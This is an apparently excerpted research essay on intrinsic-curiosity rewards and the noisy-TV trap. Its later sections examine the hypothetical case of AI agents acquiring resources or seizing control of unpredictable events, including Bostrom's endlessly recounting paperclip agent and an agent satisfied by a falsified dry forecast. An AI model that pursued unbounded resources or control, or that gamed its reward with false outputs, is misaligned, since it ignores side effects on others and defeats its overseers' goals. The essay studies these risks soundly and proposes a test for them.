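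One early remedy was to predict only the features of the scene the agent can influence, which filters out a television playing on its own. This fails when the agent has the remote control, as in the maze.

### Subtracting the noise

A more direct remedy is to estimate the noise and deduct it from the reward. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, used the training method of Kendall and Gal, in which a network predicts the next image and also the variance of its own error at each pixel. The reward is the average over all pixels of

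(actual value − predicted value)² − η × predicted variance

where η is a weight that the researchers set to 1 or 2. Take a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. Once the network has learned to predict a variance of 0.25, the reward with η = 1 is zero. If a pixel in a new room has the same error but a predicted variance of only 0.05, it still pays 0.20.

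Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in small grid mazes where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Agents rewarded for raw prediction error visited far fewer places when this action was available, while agents with noise subtraction were almost unaffected. The results were similar in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, where the distracting action showed random photographs.

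The Atari game Bank Heist also contains a trap that the experimenters had not added. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves. A curious agent learned to keep going in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. With noise subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze but scored worse, so a rising game score is poor evidence that an agent is exploring.

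Noise estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge, and an exploring agent needs them most there. If an estimate includes errors from a poorly fitted model, it will also make something learnable look like noise.

### Learning the floor

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, derive a similar reward from a different starting point. They want to pay the agent for every reduction in its model's error, on everything it has seen so far. Suppose the error on one square of a grid falls from 7 to 5, then to 2 and finally to 1. The separate reductions of 2, 3 and 1 add up to 6, which is simply the first error minus the last. The intermediate errors always cancel in this way, so if future rewards count as much as present ones, the agent can receive the whole amount on each visit:

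reward = error now − error at the end of training

Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the error that remains after each model update. For pure noise, the final error is the noise floor.

The test was a grid of 30 by 30 squares, each of which showed the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each square always showed the same picture. In the other half, every visit produced a new random one. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's average error on the fixed pictures, over five runs:

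| Reward | Final error on fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the picture | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited squares | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicts grey for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, on any picture. The agent rewarded for raw error did no better, so it had learned essentially nothing about the fixed pictures. The two novelty rewards use random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights. An input counts as new if the copy is poor. RND worked fairly well on positions but failed on pictures, because every random picture is new.

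An agent that moved at random also did better than one rewarded for how much a single update reduced its model's prediction error. One likely reason is that this reward measures improvement on the same picture the model was just trained on. After an update on a random picture, the model predicts that picture slightly better, so the agent is rewarded even though the update doesn't help the model predict the next one.

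The critic came within 5% of the true floor for the random pictures by step 400, long before the model had learned the fixed ones. If the critic's estimate is too low, the reward stays high, so the agent keeps returning and collects the data needed to correct the estimate. But if the estimate is too high, the agent stops visiting the square and the error persists. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps among the fixed pictures, compared with 95% when it knew the true floor.

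The critic also treats any error this particular model can't remove as noise. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, and for a single agent it probably is. But a researcher shouldn't assume that every square the critic marks "unlearnable" is random, since a larger model might learn some of them.

### Disagreement and learning progress

Another approach trains several models on the same experience and rewards the agent with the variance of their predictions, so it doesn't need to estimate noise. For a pixel that is randomly 0 or 1, three models might begin by predicting 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a variance of 0.06. After enough observations they all predict about 0.5, and the variance is close to zero even though every prediction is still wrong by 0.5. The predictions still differ in an unfamiliar room, so the agent goes there. Training several models takes more computation,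 and the reward can disappear too early because models in an ensemble can agree while there is still more to learn.

Learning progress pays for improvement instead. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call their version learning progress monitoring, or LPM. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update:

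reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

If the squared error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the reward is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. For the random pixel, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the reward is zero. The reward is steadier when it uses an expected error rather than a single measurement. Hou and colleagues prove that with a single measurement the reward can be negative even when the model has learned something.

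They also prove that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least proportional to it. The proof assumes Gaussian noise of constant size, which random photographs do not satisfy. A lower bound also does not show that the experience with more information always earns the higher reward. Because the reward depends on proportional improvement, cutting an error from 0.0004 to 0.0001 earns the same reward as cutting it from 0.4 to 0.1, so an agent could spend a long time perfecting what it already knows.

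In a test with handwritten digits, one kind of image always led to the same next image, and another led to a random one. LPM's rewards for both kinds had faded after about 150 steps. With noise subtraction, the rewards took about 400 steps to fade, and the method gave higher rewards for the random images in the meantime.

Hou and colleagues then compared exploration in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 positions. LPM reached the most positions when a wall flickered with random pixels (1,434) and when the agent's view was replaced with a random photograph whenever it stood idle (1,340). Without noise, EDT, which rewards places that seem many steps away from those already visited, reached the most positions (1,276). LPM reached about 1,269, inferred from its overall average.

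The widest comparison used a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could take an action that froze the car and returned random readings. The table gives the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent reached, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (LPM) | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement among models | 91% | 61% |
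| Distance from visited states (EDT) | 82% | 54% |
| Novelty (RND) | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |
| Error in features the agent controls | 91% | 13% |

Noise reduced LPM's performance the least, but its lead over disagreement could be chance because its results varied widely between runs. Without noise, disagreement did clearly better than LPM. Noise subtraction did very well in its inventors' tests, but in this comparison it came last without noise and close to last with it. Such methods depend on settings that researchers tune for each environment, so results from a method's own inventors should be trusted somewhat less.

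In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while the competing methods needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores. Learning progress can therefore guide an agent through long stretches without reward.

Bhaskara and Wang's grid results for one-step progress seem to conflict with the results for LPM, but LPM's smoothing is designed to fix the weakness that the grid exposed. Neither comparison includes the other's method. Rewards that don't use prediction error may also resist noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that learns how states follow one another in time and that covered an entire 256 by 256 grid despite a noisy region.

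An agent rewarded for learning progress can leave too early when something is slow to learn. If the error only starts to fall after a thousand attempts, the agent earns no reward before then and moves on. If its model forgets, the agent could instead stay too long, earning the same reward repeatedly by relearning a room.

### Ideal agents that seek knowledge

These practical rewards all try to approximate information gain, the expected change in the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Theorists have studied agents that can calculate it exactly. Such an agent starts with a list of possible environments, gives each a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. The entropy formula used for ensembles then splits its uncertainty about the next observation, here in bits:

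| Next observation | Total surprise | From chance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, channels known to be random | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Room, first visit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room, later visits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent maximises the total surprise, and an information-seeking agent maximises only the last column. In an environment without chance, the two columns are equal, so the agents behave the same way. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist conceded that an agent he helped design in 2011 worked only in such environments. Elsewhere it might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proposed the information-seeking agent to fix this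 and showed that it does not treat noise as information.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small working versions of these agents. In one experiment, a 10-by-10 grid had a source of random signals next to the starting point. Two kinds of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring to watch it, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally.

In a grid without the noise source, the information-seeking agent visited 99% of the reachable tiles within 200 steps, compared with 73% and 87% for the entropy-seeking agents. But it visited only 77% when its hypotheses differed only in the location of a single reward dispenser, because once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. The list of hypotheses alone determines what counts as knowledge for such an agent.

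The main assumption behind these results is that the true environment is on the list. Suppose an agent believes that the television follows a schedule fixed in advance, with every possible schedule equally likely. Each channel it sees rules out fifteen sixteenths of the remaining schedules, an information gain of 4 bits. The agent will watch for as long as an entropy-seeking agent would, and no observation can contradict its belief. Its forecasts do not improve, since it still gives each channel a probability of 1/16. Checking whether forecasts of new observations improve would therefore expose the problem, but measuring information gain alone would not.

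A more realistic agent might know that the channels are random but not how often each comes up. Watching would teach it something at first, but after 1,000 steps it would gain only about 0.01 bits per step, and the unexplored room would be far more attractive.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, test such rewards against a stricter standard. Under this standard, one way of acting explores strictly better than another if its records could be used to imitate the other's observations in every possible world, but not the reverse. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first move commits it permanently to inspection or play. With inspection, it learns at once whether the alarm will ring, but the display then stays dark. With play, it gets no such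 answer, but the display keeps showing digits and colours with a known random element.

An agent rewarded for surprise chooses play at any discount rate. An agent rewarded for information gain chooses inspection if it discounts future rewards at all; without discounting, the two choices tie at 2 bits. The longer no alarm sounds, the less probable a future alarm becomes, so on average the playing agent also learns almost everything eventually. But at any given moment it can't rule out a later alarm, which the inspecting agent could have done at the first step.

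This tie requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero initial probability, total information gain always gives a higher reward to strictly better exploration.

Similar-looking rewards don't have this guarantee. Suppose one option reveals four unknown bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. An agent rewarded for the total change in its probabilities gets 1.875 from the first option, because the probability of one of the 16 possible worlds rises from 1/16 to 1 and the rest fall to zero. It gets 1 for each single bit, or 3 in total from the second option, so it chooses the second option even though it learns less.

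Calculating exact information gain also takes a lot of computation. In Aslanides's program, planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. With one hypothesis per tile, doubling the sides of the grid makes planning take 16 times as long. If the hypotheses include every computable environment, no ordinary program can calculate the ideal choice. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that for a finite lifetime, a program can approach a nearly ideal choice but can't determine when it has come close enough.

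Information gain also doesn't measure usefulness, so a pure knowledge-seeker would learn the colour of every wall in a building before doing any work. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, surveys knowledge-seekers alongside BayesExp, a design that limits this behaviour. BayesExp pursues the task's reward most of the time and explores only in bursts, when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time.

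### Choosing training data

A developer who pays people to label examples has the same problem as a curious agent. Uncertainty sampling, a simple form of active learning, requests labels for the examples on which the model's forecast has the highest entropy. Suppose two equally plausible models give these probabilities that a picture shows a tumour:

| Picture | Forecasts | Total entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
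|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, experts split evenly | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Clear but unfamiliar | 1% and 99% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar and slightly blurred | 10% and 70% | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the blurred picture level with the clear one and above the slightly blurred one, even though the blurred picture's label would be random and give the models no useful information. In a large collection, this rule can spend much of the labelling budget on such pictures. Selection by information gain ranks the blurred picture last. This method works only as well as the models' disagreement reflects gaps in what they have learned, and it may favour labels that provide a lot of information about the model but little about the cases that matter.

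When the labels already exist, a developer can instead select the points that are still learnable. This takes a reference model, trained on separate data, whose loss serves as an estimate of the noise:

learnable loss = current model's loss − reference model's loss

If a picture is wrongly labelled and both models give the recorded label a probability of 2%, each has a loss of 5.6 bits and the difference is zero. The difference is also close to zero for a picture that both models have mastered. If a picture is correctly labelled and the current model gives the label a probability of 10% while the reference model gives it 90%, the difference is 3.2 bits, and the picture is worth training on. Ranking by the current model's loss alone would put the wrongly labelled picture first, because its loss is 5.6 bits and the correctly labelled picture's is 3.3.

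This method applies the critic's reward to a dataset, and it can fail in the same way. If the reference model has seen few examples of a rare disease, it will give the correct label a low probability too. The difference is then small, so the developer discards valid examples as noise. As with the ambiguous X-rays, a second independent opinion on a sample of the discarded pictures would help reveal this mistake.

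### Testing a design

Most of these experiments compare noise with things that are easy to learn, so a method can succeed by avoiding anything difficult. A better test would have three areas: one that is random, one that the agent can learn quickly, and one whose pattern becomes visible only after long study. A good agent should leave the random area early and keep studying the third. For a language-model agent, the areas could be tools. The first would return random strings, the second useful documents, and the third coded messages that the agent can decipher only after collecting many.

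The tester should measure how well the agent predicts new observations from each area, since surprise, game scores and the intrinsic reward can all rise without learning. Information gain is the best choice for a small problem with a known list of possibilities. For large networks, disagreement is a reasonable default if enough compute is available, but learning progress is the stronger candidate where noise is common.

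| Reward or selection rule | Added cost | Remaining failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Little | Stays with anything it cannot predict | Add a source of pure noise |
| Error minus estimated noise | A second output or network | Abandons places whose noise it overestimates | Force return visits to abandoned places |
| Disagreement among models | Several models | Ignores gaps on which the models agree | Include an answer that depends on a missing fact |
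| Learning progress | A second network and a record of errors | Gives up on slow learning | Add a pattern that takes long study |
| Exact information gain | Time that grows steeply with the number of hypotheses | Studies noise if no hypothesis allows for chance | See whether forecasts improve |
| Loss above a reference model | Separate labelled data | Discards rare but valid examples | Relabel a sample of the discards |

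## From unpredictability to control

An agent rewarded for surprise may watch a source of noise forever, which wastes its time but does little other harm. More worryingly, an agent might try to get rid of the unpredictability, either by acquiring more and more resources to forecast an event or by taking control of whatever causes it.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that confusing chance with ignorance leads an agent to seek resources or control runs as follows:

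1. An agent's success depends on an event that is partly due to chance.
2. The agent mistakes the chance for a gap in its knowledge.
3. It therefore expects more data, instruments or computing power to make the event predictable.
4. They never do, so it keeps acquiring them or turns to controlling the event instead.
5. Neither its goal nor its circumstances give it a reason to stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an agent that fits the last premise. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made all ten, the agent would still rather count them again than stop, no matter how many times it has already counted.

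Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it has ten paperclips, and each recount halves the remaining doubt by catching possible mistakes. The first recount raises its chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, the next by 0.025, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero. If each recount carried a penalty equivalent to 0.01 percentage points, the agent would stop after three. But its goal gives no weight to time, energy or anything else it uses up, so it keeps recounting.

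The number of paperclips is a fact, and checking reduces this agent's doubt about it, so the agent has not confused chance with ignorance. The example shows what can happen when a goal ignores the downsides of pursuing it, and it would apply equally to an agent that understood chance perfectly.

Suppose a paperclip might also snap at random after the count. A confused agent might recount, hoping to learn which one will snap. An agent that understood the risk would see that recounting can't help, but would have a reason to lock the paperclips in a vault or make spares.

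In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued more generally that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. The psychologist Steven Pinker has questioned whether this is inevitable. If Bostrom is right, an agent can seek resources without misunderstanding anything, so the argument from confusion depends on showing that the confusion makes the problem worse.

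### A storm that nobody can forecast

Suppose a storm has a 30% chance of hitting a warehouse and would destroy goods worth 100, an expected loss of 30. Moving the goods in time costs 40, which is more than the expected loss. With a perfect forecast, the owner would move them only when a storm was coming, at an average cost of 12, so the forecast would be worth 18. If nobody can forecast the storm, better instruments are worth nothing, but preventing the storm would still be worth up to 30.

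Suppose also that new instruments cost 10 and preventing the storm costs 25. The expected total costs are:

| Plan | If the storm cannot be forecast | If instruments would forecast it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 30 | 30 |
| Buy instruments, move the goods only if a storm is coming | 40 | 22 |
| Prevent the storm | 25 | 25 |

An agent that correctly attributes the storm to chance prevents it. An agent that mistakes the chance for a gap in its knowledge buys the instruments, expecting a total cost of 22, but its true expected cost is 40. The correct diagnosis therefore makes control more attractive. No price of prevention reverses this, because the mistaken agent would choose prevention only below 22, while the correct one would choose it at any price below 30.

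Confusion can still lead an agent to keep buying data. After the first instruments fail, their cost can't be recovered, and an agent that still expects the next set to work would pay up to 18 for it. If it never revises that expectation, its spending has no limit. An agent that initially gave even odds that the storm was forecastable would pay at most 9 for the first set, and less after each failure. It might eventually turn to prevention, but only because it had begun to correct its mistake.

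A different mistake leads directly to attempts at control. Suppose the agent believes that a ritual costing 5 cuts the chance of a storm from 30% to 20%. It values that reduction at 10, so it pays for the ritual, which has no effect. The agent is wrong about what influences the storm, which is a separate matter from what predicts it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't prevent one, and anyone can place a die with the six facing up even though nobody can predict a fair throw.

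Even an agent with a good reason to prefer control will act on it only if three conditions hold. Prevention must cost less than the expected loss. The agent must have some means of preventing storms, unlike a program that can only book lorries. Its goal must also ignore side effects. If stopping the storm would send the rain to a neighbour and cause 20 of damage there, an agent that counted this damage would value prevention at 10 and refuse to pay 25. These conditions matter whether or not the agent understands chance, and a developer can change them without first correcting its confusion.

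### Agents that reduce surprise by acting

Researchers have built agents that seek control because of unpredictability, by rewarding them for it. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the usual exploration reward, so that their agents earned more for familiar situations:

reward = log p(new state)

Here p is the probability that the agent's model gives to the new state, based on the states it has seen so far in that attempt. The researchers give the example of a robot that can stand outside in changing weather or build a shelter. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be any of eight kinds, so each step outside brings 3 bits of surprise. If building the shelter takes five unfamiliar steps at 6 bits each, and staying inside brings almost no surprise, the shelter is worth building for a robot with more than ten steps ahead of it.

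With this reward alone, agents learned to play Tetris, avoid damage in the video game Doom and keep a simulated humanoid from falling. In a maze where enemies chased them, they learned to reach a room the enemies could not enter, even though this meant more surprise at first because the doors appeared in different places each time. Berseth and colleagues chose these tasks because disruptive things happen in them whatever the agent does. Such an agent can earn a high reward by standing still in an environment where nothing changes by itself.

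The experiments show that a motive to reduce surprise can produce skilled control, but confusion played no part in it. The reward depends only on how often each state occurs. A television that cycles through 16 channels in a fixed order is predictable, yet it gives an agent the same low reward as one that picks channels at random, so the agent would have the same reason to switch off either. The agents were small networks in simple simulations, and they sought stability because the researchers rewarded them for it.

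### Small pushes to the weather

Weather modification is a real case of trying to control something unpredictable. In September 1961, an aircrew seeded the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther with eight canisters of silver iodide. A second aircraft then measured a fall in the storm's energy nearby. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the start of attempts to weaken such storms. The US programme that followed, Project Stormfury, ran for about two decades without confirming that seeding had a robust effect. Hurricanes also weaken on their own, so a single success like this may have been luck.

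Chaos is a better reason to think control might be possible. Small errors grow fast enough to limit weather forecasts to about two weeks, and small interventions grow in the same way. If differences double every day, the effect of a push grows about 1,000-fold in ten days.

The hard part is knowing which way to push. Suppose the error in the estimated starting state is 1 unit and the push is 0.1 units. After ten days, the push has shifted the weather by about 100 units, but the error has grown to about 1,000, so the controller can't tell where the weather will end up. It can do better by planning only a short time ahead and measuring again before each push.

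Many earlier simulations avoided this difficulty by comparing a storm with and without an intervention, as if the planner could foresee its whole course. Sawada and colleagues explain a stricter test, the control simulation experiment, which Miyoshi and Sun proposed in 2022. One simulation stands in for the real atmosphere, and the controller receives only imperfect measurements of it. The controller uses these measurements to estimate the current state, then runs an ensemble of forecasts. It uses the difference between the best and worst forecasts to design a small push, applies the push to the simulated atmosphere, and measures again.

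Researchers first tried such experiments on simple systems, like Lorenz's three equations from 1963. Sawada and colleagues applied a related method to a simulated tropical cyclone in a region 2,000 km across. Forecasters adjust their estimate of the atmosphere to fit new observations. The method uses the same mathematics but treats the desired future as if it were an observation, so it can find the smallest change to the present that would produce that future an hour later.

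The target was a central pressure of 960 hPa, compared with about 955 at the start (a higher pressure means a weaker storm). The controller could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre, once an hour for 72 hours. Sawada and colleagues tried six settings, from changes almost everywhere in that area to changes at very few points. Five weakened the storm by similar amounts, and the most restrictive failed. The more selective of these five dried the air about 250 km from the centre, which weakened the thunderstorms around the eye.

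Sawada and colleagues estimate that each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean. That area is small compared with a cyclone, but it is still large. They removed about 0.5 grams of vapour per kilogram of air in a layer 500 metres deep, which over 1,000 square kilometres is roughly 300,000 tonnes of water per intervention.

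The conditions also favoured the controller. Its model was identical to the one that stood in for the atmosphere, and it received wind measurements accurate to 0.1 metres per second at every second grid point. The researchers did not estimate how often the method would succeed, and they say they did not aim to show that cyclones are controllable. Still, the result corrects the storm example, because instruments that can't forecast a storm weeks ahead may be valuable to an agent that wants to steer it from hour to hour. An agent that understands chance correctly can therefore seek more data as well as more control.

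Finding a push does not require much theory. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design*, Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025) used general-purpose search programs to adjust the wind in a weather simulator and reduce total rainfall. The programs were given only the rainfall that each change produced, and had at most 300 trials. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier trials to choose the next one, reduced rainfall the most overall, particularly when there were many settings to choose.

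A controller can also work with chance instead of trying to eliminate it. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, designed one for a three-variable imitation of the atmosphere with added noise. It estimates the probability of entering a dangerous state over the next few steps and acts only when the danger passes a threshold. It then chooses the push that minimises

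danger + λ × (size of push)²

where λ sets the cost of intervening, and a separate rule caps the size of any push. The paperclip agent has neither a cost nor a cap.

### Control through AI weather models

AI weather models make the search for interventions much faster. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast to look for ways to reduce extreme rain. For each of the 219 events from 2022 that passed their threshold, they searched for changes in temperature and wind, 12 hours ahead, that would reduce rain in the following 12 hours. Each search took about eight seconds.

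GenCast builds a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Ueyama and colleagues nudged each step toward less rain, an approach that tends to keep the result close to weather that is likely under the model. At the weakest setting, average rainfall in the target areas fell by 31%, and 78% of the points with extreme rain dropped below the threshold. At the strongest setting, rainfall fell by 85% and all the points with extreme rain dropped below the threshold.

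In the cases they mapped, some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas. That is physically reasonable, but an agent responsible for only one region might ignore this kind of side effect.

For comparison, the researchers used an existing attack on weather models, which alters the input directly to change the forecast. It removed 95% of the forecast rain but changed the forecast for the rest of the world at least 4.6 times as much. In some cases the rain vanished without affecting neighbouring areas, which suggests that the attack had produced a false forecast instead of finding a way to change the weather. An agent rewarded only for a dry forecast would have no reason to prefer changing the weather to producing a false forecast.

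The gentler method may not find real interventions either. When Ueyama and colleagues applied its changes to GraphCast, rainfall decreased in the Indian and Brazilian examples and partly in the Japanese one. But GraphCast, like GenCast, learned from reconstructed past weather, so it could share GenCast's errors. AI weather models do not reliably reproduce the growth of very small disturbances, and a plan for controlling chaos depends on that growth. The researchers have not tested the changes in a physics-based model, and they acknowledge that the disturbances might quickly die out in one.

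They also chose not to alter humidity, because the sea would quickly replace any moisture removed. If they are right, the sea would also quickly reverse the drying that weakened the simulated cyclone.

In all of this work, people chose the goal and the permitted actions, and a program searched for a way to reach the goal. None of the programs decided for itself that unpredictable weather needed controlling.

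### Language models at the slot machine

Gambling tests whether a model acts as though it could influence or outguess chance. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so the average loss was 10% of every bet and the best choice was not to play. In half the games each bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100. Each model played 1,600 games of each type, across 32 versions of the prompt. This is how often they went bankrupt:

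| Model | Fixed $10 bets | Chose its own bets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

Larger bets explain part of the difference. About two fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies with free betting came from losing a single large first bet. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with three of the models, in which they set the fixed bet to the maximum allowed under free betting. Models that chose their own bets still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points depending on the limit. Some of that gap arose because models often declined to play when the fixed bet was large. But at a limit of $70, Gemini played every game under both rules, and it went bankrupt in 62% of games with free betting and 20% with fixed bets.

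The freedom to change the bet after a loss seems to matter most. Llama went bankrupt in 5% of games when it picked a bet once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could pick again every round under the same limit.

Some of the models' explanations do misread chance. After four losses in a row, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that they suggested "a potential cold streak", although any given four rounds on this machine have a 24% chance of all being losses. In another game, it inferred from two winning $5 bets and two losing $10 bets that smaller bets might help. This inference is close to a belief that the player's choices influence the machine.

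Such beliefs probably don't explain most of the bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues counted phrases about patterns and streaks, which became less common with free betting in Llama and Gemini, the two models that went bankrupt most. A prompt suggesting a hidden pattern also raised bankruptcies less than prompts telling the model to set a target or maximise its money. Talk of recovering losses increased more consistently with free betting, in five of the six models. These counts rely on keywords that the researchers did not check against human judgement.

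Telling the models the odds helped only a little. Among prompts with the same number of added instructions, those that gave both the chance of winning and the payout had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. If ignorance of the odds had been the main problem, the improvement should have been much larger. The models often had the information they needed and did not act on it, as with the agents that kept using a failed search tool.

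Asking models to set their own target had a larger effect. In a related investment game where every gamble lost money on average, it raised bankruptcies from about 19% to 36%. A player should stop on reaching a target, but models often raised theirs during play. When only targets stated outright are counted, this happened in 25% to 37% of games with the target prompt and almost never without it. This resembles Bostrom's agent more than the slot-machine result does, because the goal itself does not end the activity.

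### The illusion of control

Psychologists use the term "illusion of control" for expecting a higher chance of personal success than the real odds justify. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for this and 29 other biases, with 1,000 tests per bias. For the illusion of control, each model received a scenario in which an organisation had hired it to supervise a business activity that typically succeeds 50% of the time, and estimated its own chance of success. Most versions of the scenario added a detail that makes people overconfident, such as competition, familiarity with the task or freedom to choose how to run it.

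GPT-4o scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. By the study's usual formula, that is about what a model would score if it always answered 59% instead of 50%. The effect is modest and may not be an illusion, because someone who knows an activity well and can choose how to run it might really succeed more often than average. A lottery or a throw of dice would be a cleaner test, because familiarity can't improve the odds in either.

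On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.65 for wanting more information before acting. The average across models was 0.54, the highest for any of the 30 biases. The two tests differ too much to compare closely, and the information test did not establish that the extra information would be useless. But the pattern fits the storm example, in which misreading chance leads to buying data.

There is little newer evidence. *CogBias* (2026) lists the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak of bad luck makes a win more likely, among the biases of language models, but the finding it cites for GPT models is from 2023. Mai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 treated suggestive coincidences almost like documented connections. This might be a first step towards trying to influence chance events, but their experiments did not let the model try to do so.

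### Testing the full chain

No known study has shown an agent seeking control because it mistook chance for a gap in its knowledge. Models sometimes see patterns in noise, some agents give up rewards to get useless information, and an agent rewarded for low surprise learns to control its surroundings. These results come from different systems and have different causes, so they do not show that one behavior leads to the next.

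The warehouse example could become a direct test. An agent would manage the goods through many simulated storm seasons, using the prices in the table. It could buy instruments, move the goods, pay for a device that is supposed to prevent storms, or do nothing. In half the runs, the tester would tell the agent that no instrument can forecast the storms. In the other half, the agent would have to learn this from experience. Before each purchase, the tester would ask the agent how much it expects the instruments to improve its forecasts and the device to reduce the risk.

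If agents seek control because they mistake randomness for a gap they can close, those that know the storms are unforecastable should buy the device less often. But the calculation for the storm predicts that they should buy it more often, in place of instruments.

The device should work in some runs and do nothing in others. Paying 25 for a working device is sensible, so only continued payments for a useless one would show an illusion of control. The agent can find out which it has fairly quickly, since ten straight seasons without a storm would happen less than 3% of the time with a useless device. In another version, the working device could send each storm to a neighbouring warehouse, to test whether the agent still buys it when someone else bears the loss.
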